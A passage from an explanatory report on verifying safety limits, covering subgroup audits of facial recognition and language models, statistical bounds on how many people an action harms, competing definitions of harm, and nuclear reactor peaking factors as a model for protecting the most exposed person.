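
She also has to allow for the number of groups. With 1,000 groups and no real differences, a test at the usual 5% level would raise about 50 false alarms. Stricter tests prevent this but make real harm harder to detect. It is therefore safer to make the developer show that every group is below the limit. With 20 groups, each would need 147 people without harm instead of 74 to keep the overall confidence at 95%. For groups too small for that, a regulator can assess the risk to a hypothetical person, as HSE does near chemical plants.

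#### Predictions that hold within every group

A world model's predictions can have the same weakness. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 people a 4% chance of harm, and 40 of them are harmed. The model is *calibrated*, meaning that events it gives a 4% chance happen 4% of the time. But if 30 of those 40 people belong to a group of 250, that group's rate of harm is 12%, and everyone else's is 1.3%.

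*Multicalibration* requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, including overlapping groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it and proved it can be achieved if the groups are not too small. The method repeatedly searches for a group whose predictions are too high or too low and corrects them. The resulting predictor need only be slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

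A verifier that relies on a multicalibrated model would detect the 12%, but multicalibration does not limit the harm, so the specification still needs a cap for each group.

### What recent audits found

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated software that British police use to compare pictures of suspects with the Police National Database. Its results include how often a search returned a candidate when the person in the picture was not in the database. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports these rates:

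| Person in the picture | Searches that wrongly returned a candidate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black man | 0.4% |
| Black woman | 9.9% |

The rate for Black people as a whole hides a 25-fold difference between Black men and Black women. A rate for everyone would hide even more. If 85% of searches were for white people, 10% for Asian people and 5% for Black people, the overall rate would be only 0.7%.

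These rates apply to a less accurate setting of the software. Police forces lobbied to use a setting they knew to be biased because the more accurate one returned fewer possible suspects, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the Home Office said in December 2025 it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. But the campaign group Big Brother Watch says a later inspection found that police were still using the old one.

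The laboratory's figures do not show how many innocent people the police investigated, and nobody can calculate that number from them without better police records. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* says that forces make over 300,000 searches a year, keep inconsistent records and do not always corroborate a match before acting on it.

Two audits of another British system reached different conclusions. Essex Police had used live facial recognition to look for people on a watchlist as they passed a camera. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the National Physical Laboratory found the system correctly identified 94% of Black men and 86% of white men on the list, a difference that was not statistically significant. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition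 over bias and accuracy risks* reports that Cambridge researchers tested the system with paid actors and found it was significantly more likely to identify Black participants.

The two findings are compatible. With 100 people in each group, an eight-point gap would fall just short of statistical significance, and an auditor would need about 220 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Conditions were also harder in the Cambridge test, where the system correctly identified only 50.7% of people on the list, compared with 89% in the laboratory's test. A regulator who read only "not statistically significant" could easily conclude that no gap exists.

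#### Language models and medical advice

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, looked for a disparity well documented among human doctors, who give less pain treatment to patients from ethnic minorities. They gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, the same medical cases while changing only the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or suggested only by the patient's name. They compared each answer with the one for a white man, using the same case and random seed.

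None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main study showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Differences in the models' pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a margin of one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were much less certain, because the first, smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

This is fairly strong evidence against a large bias in how these models rate pain in short written cases. It is weaker evidence about real consultations or the most capable models, since the panel's proprietary models were small ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The answers varied far more with the choice of model than with the patient. Depending on the configuration, the white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers.

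Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changed its answer when given the same case again. They cite research in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs, and in 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled drugs. In an earlier audit of emergency triage, they found that changing only the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. The upper end of that range is hard to explain by chance alone, but the lower end might be mostly random variation.

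*Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025) found differences in the language of medical advice that models wrote for different social groups. The advice for Indigenous and intersex patients was harder to read, and the differences grew when the researchers combined characteristics. The study did not measure patients' health, so it does not show whether anyone was harmed. Its results show why an audit should cover combinations of characteristics and more than one kind of outcome.

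### Groups that nobody recorded

All these audits require knowing which group each person belongs to. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) examines labels that are too coarse to show this. A "lung cancer" label covers solid and subsolid tumours, which look different on a scan, and a system can do well on the label overall while missing many cases of one kind. The paper reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

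It proposes three ways to find them. Experts can write a fuller list of subtypes in advance and label the test images accordingly. They can look for something the system's errors have in common. Or an algorithm can group similar images, and the auditor can compare error rates between groups. The first method works only for subtypes the experts think of, and the second only for errors somebody has already noticed.

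Clustering seems to avoid both limitations, but it often relies on the audited system's own internal representation of each image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages a network to ignore variations that seem irrelevant to its task. If the network has discarded the feature that distinguishes a group, clusters built from its representation may not show that group either. An auditor should therefore also cluster the original images, or use a model trained for a different purpose. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that methods for protecting the worst-off group usually assume somebody has already identified the groups, at least approximately.

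A limit can also protect groups that no one has identified, as long as they are large enough. If the world model includes each person's risk, the author can limit CVaR, the average risk of the worst-off share of people. Limiting the average risk of the worst-off 10% also limits it for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, because no such group can have a higher average.

If the model holds only a total, the method of bounds gives a cruder guarantee. With the delivery company's overall injury rate of 3.6%, an unrecorded group of 100 couriers could have a rate of 36%. To guarantee that no group of that size exceeds 4%, the company would have to keep the overall rate at or below 0.4%.

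## Bounding how many people an action harms when only averages are known

Splitting a total into groups shows which groups an action hurts on average. Within each group, some people may still gain while others lose, and even a perfect randomized trial cannot show how many. In such a trial, researchers choose at random who receives the action, so the two halves are otherwise alike and the difference between their results is the action's average effect. But each person is in only one half, so nobody can observe how a patient who took a drug and died would have fared without it. Researchers can sometimes give the same person both options in turn if the effects wear off, but not when the harm is death or lasting injury.

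### From two averages to a range

Suppose 10% of people do badly without an action and 8% do badly with it. Everyone then belongs to one of four types. If *b* is the share of people who do badly either way, the trial's results determine the other three shares:

| Type | Without the action | With the action | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always well | Well | Well | 82% + *b* |
| Always badly off | Badly | Badly | *b* |
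| Helped | Badly | Well | 10% − *b* |
| Harmed | Well | Badly | 8% − *b* |

The trial does not determine *b*, which could be anything from 0% to 8%. If it is 8%, the action harms nobody and helps 2%. If it is 0%, the action harms 8% and helps 10%. Either way, the average improves by two percentage points.

More generally, if a share *p*₀ does badly without the action and *p*₁ does badly with it, then

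max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀)

The lower limit holds because any increase in bad outcomes must come from people who would otherwise have been well. The upper limit holds because everyone harmed belongs both to the group that would do badly with the action and to the group that would do well without it, so the number harmed cannot exceed the size of either group. The bounds are *sharp*, meaning that every value between them is consistent with the data. They are an example of the *Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds*, which limit how far two events can overlap when only the probability of each is known. The method of bounds for group totals uses the same arithmetic.

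Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm*, calls the share of people an action harms the *fraction negatively affected*. He gives the example of a website where half the users shown the old version click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped half the users from clicking and led the other half to click.

### What a recorded trait adds

A recorded trait, such as age or a blood test result, can settle how many people an action harms. Suppose that in the first example, the action lowers the rate of bad outcomes from 20% to 0% in the half of people who have some trait, and raises it from 0% to 16% in the other half. The overall rates are still 10% and 8%. The action harms nobody in the first half, because none of them do badly with it. In the second half, nobody would have done badly without the action, so it harms all 16% who do badly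 with it, which is exactly 8% of everyone.

Data on a different trait could instead prove that the action harms nobody. If 8% of people have a condition that makes them do badly with or without the action, and the action lowers the rate of bad outcomes among everyone else from about 2.2% to 0%, the overall rates are again 10% and 8%.

In these examples, the data determine the exact fraction harmed because one of the two outcomes is certain in every group. Kallus proves that this is possible only in such cases. Otherwise, traits can only narrow the range. If the rate goes from 15% to 4% in one half and from 5% to 12% in the other, the action harms at least 3.5% of people (half of 12% − 5%) and at most 8%.

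The upper limit stayed the same in that example, as it usually does for rare outcomes. Within a group, it equals the rate of bad outcomes with the action, unless the group's rates with and without the action add up to more than 100%. A trait therefore lowers the limit only by identifying people who are very likely to do badly. Safety guarantees depend on the upper limit, because a lower limit can prove that an action harms people but not that it is safe.

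### Estimating the range from data

When a trial records many traits, few participants share the same combination, so the analyst has to predict each person's two rates with a statistical model. Simply putting these predictions into the formula would carry their errors into the result. Kallus reduces this problem as follows, here for the upper limit:

1. The analyst divides the data into, say, five parts, and makes predictions for each part with models trained on the other four.
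2. For each person, she uses the predictions to choose the smaller of the two possible upper limits, *p*₁ or 1 − *p*₀.
3. She corrects the predicted limit with the person's actual result, giving more weight to results from an option that few similar people received.
4. She averages the corrected values over everyone and uses their spread to calculate a margin of error.

A mistake in the second step means using the larger limit, which is still valid. In a randomized trial, the analyst knows each person's chance of receiving each option, so in large samples the third step cancels errors in the predictions. The estimate may then be higher than necessary, but it remains an upper limit.

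In simulated data with seven traits, the true range for the share of people harmed narrowed from 0–50% to exactly 25% as the traits became better predictors. Kallus then used a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, public job counselling or private job counselling, and recorded who found work within six months. Moving people from private to public counselling looked slightly beneficial on average. Without traits, the data were consistent with the change harming nobody. Using traits raised the lower limit on the share harmed above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people who stayed unemployed under public counselling would have found work under private counselling. The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling.

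This is good evidence that some people lost, but the method can prove harm only when a group of people with shared traits loses on average. The lower limit equals the average loss among people in such groups. If every group gains on average, the limit is zero, even if many individuals lose.

### Choosing whom to treat under a cap on harm

Later researchers have looked for rules that offer an action only to some people and cap the share harmed. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, rank each new person among trial participants by how safe the action is predicted to be for them. They then count the participants ranked as safer whom the action might have harmed, which includes those who did badly with it and those who did well without it but might have done badly with it. The new person receives the action only if these participants are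 a small enough share of the trial. If the trial is randomized and the new person comes from the same population, the chance that this person receives the action and is harmed by it stays below the cap. This guarantee holds for trials of any size, even if the safety predictions are inaccurate.

They tested the rule on data from an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory, while a control group had a neutral conversation with it. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 out of 100 afterwards. The cap on harm was 2.5%, and the test group had 667 people:

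| Rule | People treated | Estimated upper limit on share harmed | Estimated share with a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Maximise good outcomes under the cap | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Maximise people treated under the cap | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| Treat 2.5% at random | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

Without traits, the upper limit on the share of people harmed by treating everyone would have been 10%, because everyone who would have had a good outcome after the neutral conversation might have been harmed. Bad outcomes were common enough in this experiment for traits to lower that limit to 3.9%. The cap reduced good outcomes by only about two percentage points. The standard errors on the harm estimates are about one percentage point, so the evidence that the rule respects the cap comes mainly from the proof.

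The cap also applies to the whole population, so one small group could suffer most of the harm. Jin and Egami suggest applying the method separately within each group that needs protection, which requires enough trial participants from each.

Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, rank groups by their average gain divided by the largest share that the action could harm. In one example, a better treatment raises one group's success rate from 15% to 65% and another's from 55% to 95%. The first group gains more (50 points against 40), but the treatment could harm up to 15% of its members, compared with at most 5% of the second. The ratios are 3.3 and 8, so the second group gets the treatment first if the limit on harm doesn't allow treating both.

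For a breast cancer trial of 987 patients, this ranking differed substantially from one based on average gain. It was also unreliable. In simulations with the trial's sample sizes, only about half of the groups that belonged in the top three or top six appeared there.

#### Whether hidden harm should change the decision

In an example devised by Mueller and Pearl and discussed by Scauda and colleagues, a treatment cuts the death rate by 28 percentage points among both women and men. It saves 28% of women and kills none, but it saves 49% of men and kills another 21%, who would otherwise have lived. Trial data alone could not reveal this difference, so the example assumes a second dataset from outside the trial.

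If nobody can tell in advance which men the treatment would kill, there is a strong case for treating the men anyway, because it raises each man's chance of survival by 28 points. Scauda and colleagues consider this choice very difficult to resolve for an individual, but argue that women should come first when there is not enough treatment for everyone. Doctors also have reason to look for a trait that identifies the 21% of men the treatment would kill, because they could then save the 49% without killing anyone.

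#### Decisions in sequence

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the idea to systems that make a sequence of decisions. The method subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the share of people for whom an action turns out worse than a reference action. In the paper's example, four patients choose between surgery and medication twice. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but harms patients in half of the cases. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and halves the harm.

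A Markov decision process does not determine the penalty, because it gives the probabilities of outcomes under each action separately. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume a correlation ρ between the outcomes that the same person would have under the two actions. If both follow normal distributions, then

share harmed = Φ(−*d* / *s*), where *s*² = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

Here *d* is the average gain, σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations with and without the action, and Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. For an average gain of 1 and standard deviations of 2, the share harmed is 13% if ρ is 0.9, 36% if ρ is zero and 40% if ρ is −0.9. No amount of data on the two actions can show which value of ρ is right, so they recommend trying a range. A verifier would have to use the worst value of ρ that the author cannot rule out.

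Their definition also compares only the immediate outcomes of each decision. An action that leaves a patient no worse today but much worse next month does not count as harmful, though the lower reward next month may still discourage it.

### Specifications that compare with doing nothing

The example specification in Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA's programme limits harm relative to doing nothing, so it requires more from a world model than a prediction of what the system will do. A model that handles one action at a time, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, gives each person's chance of harm with and without the system, just as a trial gives average rates with and without a treatment.

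Suppose about 1% of a town's 10,000 residents die each year, and a new system has no effect on any of them. A model that gives each resident a 1% chance of death with or without the system is accurate. But it is also consistent with a system that kills 100 people a year and saves another 100, so a verifier that relies on this model alone cannot certify that the system is harmless.

To do better than averages allow, the model has to represent what would happen to the same person with and without the system, under the same chance events. The system does not affect the weather or a resident's heart condition, so the modeller can hold these fixed, run the model both ways, and count the people who are injured only with the system. Choosing what to hold fixed relies on assumptions about cause and effect, which the modeller has to defend with evidence about the mechanism.

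If the plant is the only source of exposure in the town with a safe average, a model of each resident's exposure shows that the 200 injured people would be well without the plant, so it harms exactly 2% of residents.

Where the mechanism is less clear, an author can choose an outcome that never happens without the system. Nobody can die from the plant's gas if the plant releases none, so the share of people harmed equals the share who die from the gas, and an ordinary limit on the probability of such deaths is enough. But this leaves out indirect harm, such as the death of a heart patient whose ambulance was busy with the plant's evacuation.

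### Which comparison counts as harm

Researchers disagree about what to compare an outcome with when deciding whether an action harmed someone. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens and colleagues, 2022) uses a default action, which may be doing nothing. An action harms someone if its outcome is worse for them than the default action's would have been. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of wellbeing. Under this definition, an action harms someone if the outcome is below that level and taking the action rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one.

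| Case | Doing nothing as the default action | Definition of Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A drug saves a dying patient but leaves her lame, and another drug would have cured her | No harm | Harm, if the default level is full health |
| A system stays silent while smoke fills a house, and an alarm would have saved the resident | No harm | Harm |
| A system vents gas from one plant, and otherwise a second plant would have vented the same gas | No harm | Harm |
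| A system makes very clean air dirtier, but keeps it within the legal limit | Harm | No harm, if the default level is air at the legal limit |

The third case depends on the definition of cause in the companion paper *Quantifying Harm* (2022). Under that definition, an analyst deciding whether the first plant's release caused an injury may hold other variables at their actual values. The second plant vented nothing. If that is held fixed and the first plant does not release its gas, nobody is injured, so the release is a cause.

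Richens and colleagues object that this is too permissive. They accept that causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm, but not that it is sufficient. The first case supports them, because it seems wrong to say that the drug harmed a patient who would otherwise have died. Beckers and colleagues could avoid that conclusion by lowering the default level to survival, but then somebody has to justify the level for each kind of outcome. The second case counts against using inaction as the default, because a system whose job is to raise the alarm would meet the specification by never raising it.

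The two accounts are more similar than they appear in the table. Beckers and colleagues also define "strict harm", which does not let an analyst hold other variables fixed. Richens and colleagues say that strict harm is essentially their own definition, except that it uses whichever default action gives the most harm and ignores outcomes above the default level.

For a specification, doing nothing is a reasonable default when people manage without the system, as with a new plant. It is a poor default for a system that already balances a power grid, because almost any action is better than a blackout. The comparison also needs a fixed starting date. Suppose a system dismantles a town's manual flood pumps in January. If doing nothing means switching the system off in February, doing nothing floods the town, so nearly everything the system does from then on looks harmless.

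Scauda and colleagues use the existing policy as the baseline, which avoids both problems if that policy is acceptable. The choice of baseline can change how many people count as harmed. Suppose 20% of patients do badly without treatment, 8% do badly under a hospital's current system and 10% do badly under its replacement. The replacement may harm nobody compared with no treatment, but it harms at least 2% of patients compared with the current system.

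## Adding a margin for the worst point: peaking factors in nuclear reactors

A verifier that can bound only an average can still protect the worst-off person or place if someone can show how far the worst value can rise above the average. The ratio of the highest local value to the average is the *peaking factor*. If harm begins above 50 and no local value exceeds five times the average, an average of 10 is safe everywhere. Reactor designers use this calculation because a reactor's total power is easy to track but does not show whether a particular piece of fuel is about to fail.

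### Why total power cannot protect the fuel

The core of a pressurised water reactor contains tens of thousands of thin metal rods filled with pellets of uranium dioxide. Water flows up between the rods and carries away their heat. The metal wall of each rod, called the cladding, keeps radioactive material out of the water.

Some rods produce much more power than others because the power at any point depends on how many neutrons pass through it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Heat Generation* (1992), a handbook chapter, explains that power normally peaks near the centre of the core. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, and reflectors flatten the distribution, but the peak can move as the fuel ages or the power changes. A core that produces 3,400 MW may spread that power fairly evenly or concentrate so much of it in one area that the fuel there fails.

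Too much heat can melt the pellets. According to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which describes a Westinghouse reactor, fresh uranium dioxide melts at about 2,800 °C. The melting point falls by about 32 °C for every 10,000 megawatt-days of energy released per tonne of uranium, so older fuel has a smaller margin before it melts.

The cladding can also overheat if the water stops cooling it properly. In nucleate boiling, small bubbles form on a hot rod and carry heat away as they break off. If too much heat leaves each unit of the rod's surface, a layer of vapour forms and insulates the rod, which is called *departure from nucleate boiling* (DNB). *Thermal and Hydraulic Design* (2007), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide for staff who review reactor designs, warns that the cladding then becomes much hotter and the fuel may eventually fail and release radioactive material.

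Heat flux is the rate at which heat leaves each unit of surface area, and the critical heat flux is the level that triggers DNB. Engineers divide the critical heat flux by the actual heat flux to get the *DNB ratio*. At a ratio of 1.3, the heat flux could rise by 30% before the vapour layer formed, if the condition of the water stayed the same.

### Why one factor is not enough

The *heat flux hot-channel factor* is the highest power per unit length on any rod divided by the average power per unit length over all rods. The *enthalpy-rise hot-channel factor* is the total power of the most powerful rod divided by that of an average rod. Enthalpy is the water's heat content, which rises as the water flows up a channel.

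Suppose two rods both peak at 1.8 times the average power per unit length. The first reaches 1.8 only near its middle and averages 1.3 over its length, while the second stays at 1.8 from bottom to top. The heat flux factor is 1.8 for both, but the second rod gives the water beside it 38% more heat (1.8 / 1.3). Critical heat flux falls as the water gets hotter, so the second rod is much closer to DNB near its top, where the water is hottest and the rod still produces 1.8 times the average power. *Heat Flux Hot Channel Factor*, an article on a reactor physics website, uses a flat profile like this to show that a limit on the heat flux factor alone cannot prevent DNB.

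A limit on the enthalpy-rise factor alone would also be insufficient, because a rod could produce no more total power than average but release so much of it over a few centimetres that the pellets there melted.

The two factors average over different distances because melting depends on the heat at one spot, whereas the water collects heat along the whole channel. An author who limits the harm from an AI system also has to choose how long a period to average over. A cap on hourly exposure protects people from immediate harm, but someone who stays just below the cap all year may still accumulate a dangerous dose.

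### From the average to the peak and back

The Department of Energy's example is a 3,400 MW reactor with 193 fuel assemblies, which are bundles of 264 rods each. Every rod is 12 feet long, so the core contains 193 × 264 × 12 = 611,424 feet of fuel. The average power per foot is

3,400,000 kW / 611,424 ft = 5.56 kW/ft

If the heat flux factor is 1.83, the hottest spot produces 1.83 × 5.56 = 10.18 kW/ft.

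A safety limit requires the same calculation in reverse. The designer starts with the highest local power that the fuel can withstand and divides by the peaking factor to find the permitted average. The NRC's *FQ(Z) (RAOC-W(Z) Methodology)* (2001), which explains the limits for Westinghouse plants, gives 2.32 as a typical maximum for the heat flux factor at full power. In the example reactor, this would allow 2.32 × 5.56 = 12.9 kW/ft at the hottest spot. If 12.9 kW/ft is the fixed limit, the permitted power depends on the shape of the distribution:

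| Peaking factor | Permitted average (kW/ft) | Permitted total power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.83 | 7.05 | 4,310 |
| 2.32 | 5.56 | 3,400 |
| 2.50 | 5.16 | 3,155 |
| 3.00 | 4.30 | 2,629 |

A flatter distribution therefore lets the same fuel produce more electricity, until another limit applies, such as the DNB limit. This gives the operator a commercial reason to protect the hottest spot.

The NRC's limit on the heat flux factor rises as the reactor's power falls. Above half power, the factor may be up to 2.32 / *P*, where *P* is the fraction of full power, so at 80% power it may reach 2.9. This caps the absolute power of the hottest spot, because the factor multiplied by *P* cannot exceed 2.32. At half power or less, the limit stays at 4.64. The limit is also lower near the top of the core.

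The cap has to protect the fuel in an accident as well as in normal operation. If a large pipe breaks and the core loses its water, the cladding must stay below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). How hot it gets depends partly on the local power just before the break, so analysts assume a peaking factor when they model the accident. The operating limit keeps the actual peaking factor from exceeding the assumed one.

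### Allowing for imperfect parts and measurements

The power calculation assumes that every part matches its drawing. In a real core, a plate may contain slightly too much uranium, or the channel beside it may be slightly too narrow. Engineers allow for each such deviation with an *engineering subfactor*, a number for how much it could worsen conditions at the hottest place.

Woodruff (1997), in *Evaluation and Selection of Hot Channel (Peaking) Factors for Research Reactor Applications*, proposed a method at Argonne National Laboratory because research reactors were using many different factors, often with little justification. His example is a small reactor at Worcester Polytechnic Institute with fuel in flat plates. The specification allows 9.28 ± 0.18 g of uranium-235 in each plate, so a plate may contain 2% too much, and the subfactor is 1.02. He calculates separate factors for the heat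 flux, the warming of the water in the channel, and the temperature difference between the plate's surface and the water:

| Source of uncertainty | Heat flux | Warming of the water | Surface-to-water difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness of the fuel layer | 1.07 | | |
| Amount of uranium in the plate | 1.02 | 1.02 | |
| Uneven spread of uranium | 1.20 | 1.10 | |
| Width of the channel | | 1.16 | 1.14 |
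| Error in measuring the reactor's power | 1.05 | 1.05 | |
| Error in calculating local power | 1.10 | 1.10 | |
| Water flow | | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Heat transfer formula | | | 1.20 |
| **All multiplied** | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.50 |
| **Combined statistically** | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Multiplying the subfactors assumes that every deviation is at its worst in the same place at the same time. Woodruff calls this conservative but somewhat unrealistic. The statistical method squares the deviations, adds them up and takes the square root. For the heat flux, this gives

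1 + √(0.07² + 0.02² + 0.20² + 0.05² + 0.10²) = 1 + √0.0578 = 1.24

The result depends mostly on the largest deviation. Halving the 20% deviation for unevenly spread uranium would lower the result to 1.17, while removing the 2% deviation for the amount of uranium would barely change it.

The choice of method strongly affects the permitted power. Woodruff predicts that bubbles would start to form on the plates at 818 kW without any subfactors, at 442 kW with the subfactors combined statistically, and at 301 kW with them multiplied. A reactor that runs at 10 kW is well below all three figures, but of the two methods, only statistical combination would permit running at 400 kW.

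Woodruff recommends the statistical method, which is reasonable when the deviations are independent. He makes an exception for the heat transfer formula and multiplies by its full factor of 1.20. This is sensible because a formula that is wrong by 20% may be wrong throughout the core.

The statistical method is also easier to justify for one spot chosen in advance than for a whole core. If any given spot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous combination of defects, and 10,000 spots run close to the peak power, about ten of them will have it. The same arithmetic applies to 10,000 residents who each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm.

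Subfactors can themselves rest on averages. To check how evenly the uranium is spread, inspectors pass X-rays through circles of the plate 0.08 inches across, and the density in each circle is allowed to differ from the average by up to 20%. Each reading is an average over its circle, so it does not show whether the uranium is clumped at one side. In older fuels, conduction through the metal smoothed out much of the resulting heat, but Woodruff warns that newer fuels with less enriched uranium usually conduct heat less well. He adds that the reasoning behind the size of the circle and the 20% tolerance seems to have been lost.

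### What 95% probability at 95% confidence means

Under the NRC's review guide, there should be at least a 95% probability, at the 95% confidence level, that the hottest rod will not undergo DNB in normal operation or in the disturbances expected during a plant's life. Engineers call this the *95/95 criterion*.

The 95% probability accounts for variation in the boiling. Engineers predict the critical heat flux with a formula fitted to experiments, and the true value is sometimes lower than the prediction. The 95% confidence accounts for the limited number of experiments, which might by chance have made the formula look more accurate than it is.

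Suppose that in a set of tests the measured critical heat flux averages exactly what the formula predicts, with a standard deviation of 9%, and that the errors follow a normal distribution. The predicted DNB ratio then has to stay above these values to meet the criterion:

| Number of tests | Lowest acceptable DNB ratio |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 1.21 |
| Unlimited | 1.17 |

Even with unlimited data, the ratio has to be above 1 because the boiling itself varies. The rest of the margin comes from having few tests, and an operator can reduce it by running more. If engineers don't want to assume a normal distribution, they can run 59 random tests and take the worst result. They can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of all cases would be no worse than that result, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

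The guide also accepts a limit under which at least 99.9% of the rods avoid DNB. In the example reactor, which has 50,952 rods, up to 50 could then experience DNB. This limit caps the number of rods affected, whereas the 95/95 limit protects the most exposed rod.

Under the guide, applicants should also identify the source of each uncertainty, label it as statistical or deterministic, and explain how they combined the uncertainties. Safety specifications could adopt this practice unchanged. The 95% figure does not transfer as easily, because damage to a fuel rod is less serious than a death, and the plant has further barriers that keep radioactive material from the public. If a system exposed a resident to a 5% chance of death whenever conditions reached the limit, and that happened only once in 50 years, her risk would still be 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times HSE's limit for the public.

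### Keeping the factor true in operation

A peaking factor that was correct at the time of the safety analysis may be wrong a month later. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021) is a template for the operating rules of Westinghouse plants, and much of its chapter on power distribution is meant to keep the factors assumed in the analysis valid.

Operators watch a few simple quantities between detailed measurements. Detectors outside the core measure differences in power between its upper and lower halves and among its four quarters. The part of the template containing the NRC's *Rod Group Alignment Limits* allows the most powerful quarter to exceed the average by no more than 2%. Above that limit, operators must cut power within two hours by at least 3% for each 1% by which that quarter exceeds the average. The template also limits how far control rods may enter the core, because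 a partly inserted rod shifts power towards the other end of the core.

These quantities don't show the hottest spot directly, so after each refuelling, operators map the power inside the core before the reactor passes 75% of full power. They normally repeat the map after every 31 days' worth of full-power operation. They multiply the measured heat flux factor by 1.0815 to cover manufacturing tolerances and measurement error, then by another factor, W, to cover the temporary peaks that ordinary changes in power could cause.

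Suppose the map shows a heat flux factor of 1.95 at full power, and W is 1.15 at that height. The first correction gives 2.11, which is below the limit of 2.32. The second gives 2.43, which is 4.5% above it, although nothing in the core is too hot now. Depending on the plant's method, the operators then have four hours to cut power by at least 4.5% or to narrow the permitted difference in power between the core's upper and lower halves.

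If the factor is too high even without W, their first step is to cut power within 15 minutes by at least 1% for each 1% of excess. If the enthalpy-rise factor is too high, they have four hours to correct it or bring the reactor below half power.

The NRC justifies the 31-day interval on the grounds that the power distribution changes slowly and is well controlled as the fuel burns. The peak can still rise between maps, so if the latest maps show it rising, operators must add at least 2% to the result or repeat the map every seven days. A separate NRC evaluation describes a revised method for cases in which the peak could rise by more than 2% between measurements.

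### Finding the hottest rod in a coarse calculation

Designers must also predict the peak before the reactor runs, but calculating the neutrons in detail around each of a core's 50,000 rods takes too much computing for everyday use. *Multi-Cycle PWR Modeling with DRAGON and PARCS* (2025), a master's thesis, describes the usual shortcut. One program simulates each type of fuel assembly in detail and replaces it with a uniform block that has equivalent average properties. A second program then models the whole core using these blocks.

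Each block is treated as uniform, so the model does not represent individual fuel rods. *Fast diagonalization for matrix-free inversion of the nodal even-parity operator* (2026) says that its core calculation "does not resolve the pins inside an assembly" (a pin is a fuel rod). The paper's results do converge as the mathematics becomes more precise, but this check compares them with a more precise solution of the same uniform blocks, so it does not test the values for single rods.

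*Pin power reconstruction* recovers the missing detail:

1. The core calculation gives the average power of each assembly and a smooth curve for how power varies across it.
2. The detailed simulation of the assembly gives each rod a *form factor*, the ratio of its power to that of the uniform block at the same place.
3. The designer multiplies the smooth value at each rod's position by the rod's form factor.

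For example, if an assembly produces 1.30 times the average power, the smooth curve at a particular rod is 5% above the assembly's average, and the rod's form factor is 1.10, then the rod produces 1.30 × 1.05 × 1.10 = 1.50 times the average. If the rod's power at its hottest height is 1.22 times its own average, the peaking factor there is 1.50 × 1.22 = 1.83.

The form factor is the weak point because the detailed simulation usually surrounds an assembly with copies of itself, but in the core its neighbour may contain older fuel or a control rod. According to the thesis, the equation for the whole core is not valid near concentrated neutron absorbers, where power can also change sharply from one rod to the next.

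Work on a related problem suggests that such errors could matter. *Verification and Performance Assessment of NuDEAL, a GPU-Accelerated Deterministic Transport Framework* (2026) compares several methods of calculating power in an experimental molten-salt reactor. On the same starting mesh, one method was wrong by up to 6% in some channels, while another stayed within 0.4%. In a three-dimensional version, the most accurate method still had a maximum error of 4.7% after more than an hour of computing. Relative errors were larger at the edge of the core, but power there is so low that they are unlikely to affect the peak.

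These figures are weak evidence about the size of reconstruction errors in ordinary reactors, because they are differences from a more detailed calculation rather than from a measurement, and because the program does not reconstruct rod powers from form factors. But an error of 6% at the hottest rod would use up most of the 8.15% that operators add for tolerances and measurement, so a designer has to test the reconstruction against detailed calculations of the actual fuel arrangement.

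### A peaking factor for the town

In the town with a safe average, the limit of 10 on the mean protects everyone only if the peaking factor is at most 50 / 10 = 5. The most exposed residents receive 57 when the mean is 8, so the peaking factor is 57 / 8 = 7.1. The limit on the mean should have been 50 / 7.1, or about 7.0. To meet that limit, the plant would have to cut its releases by about 12%.

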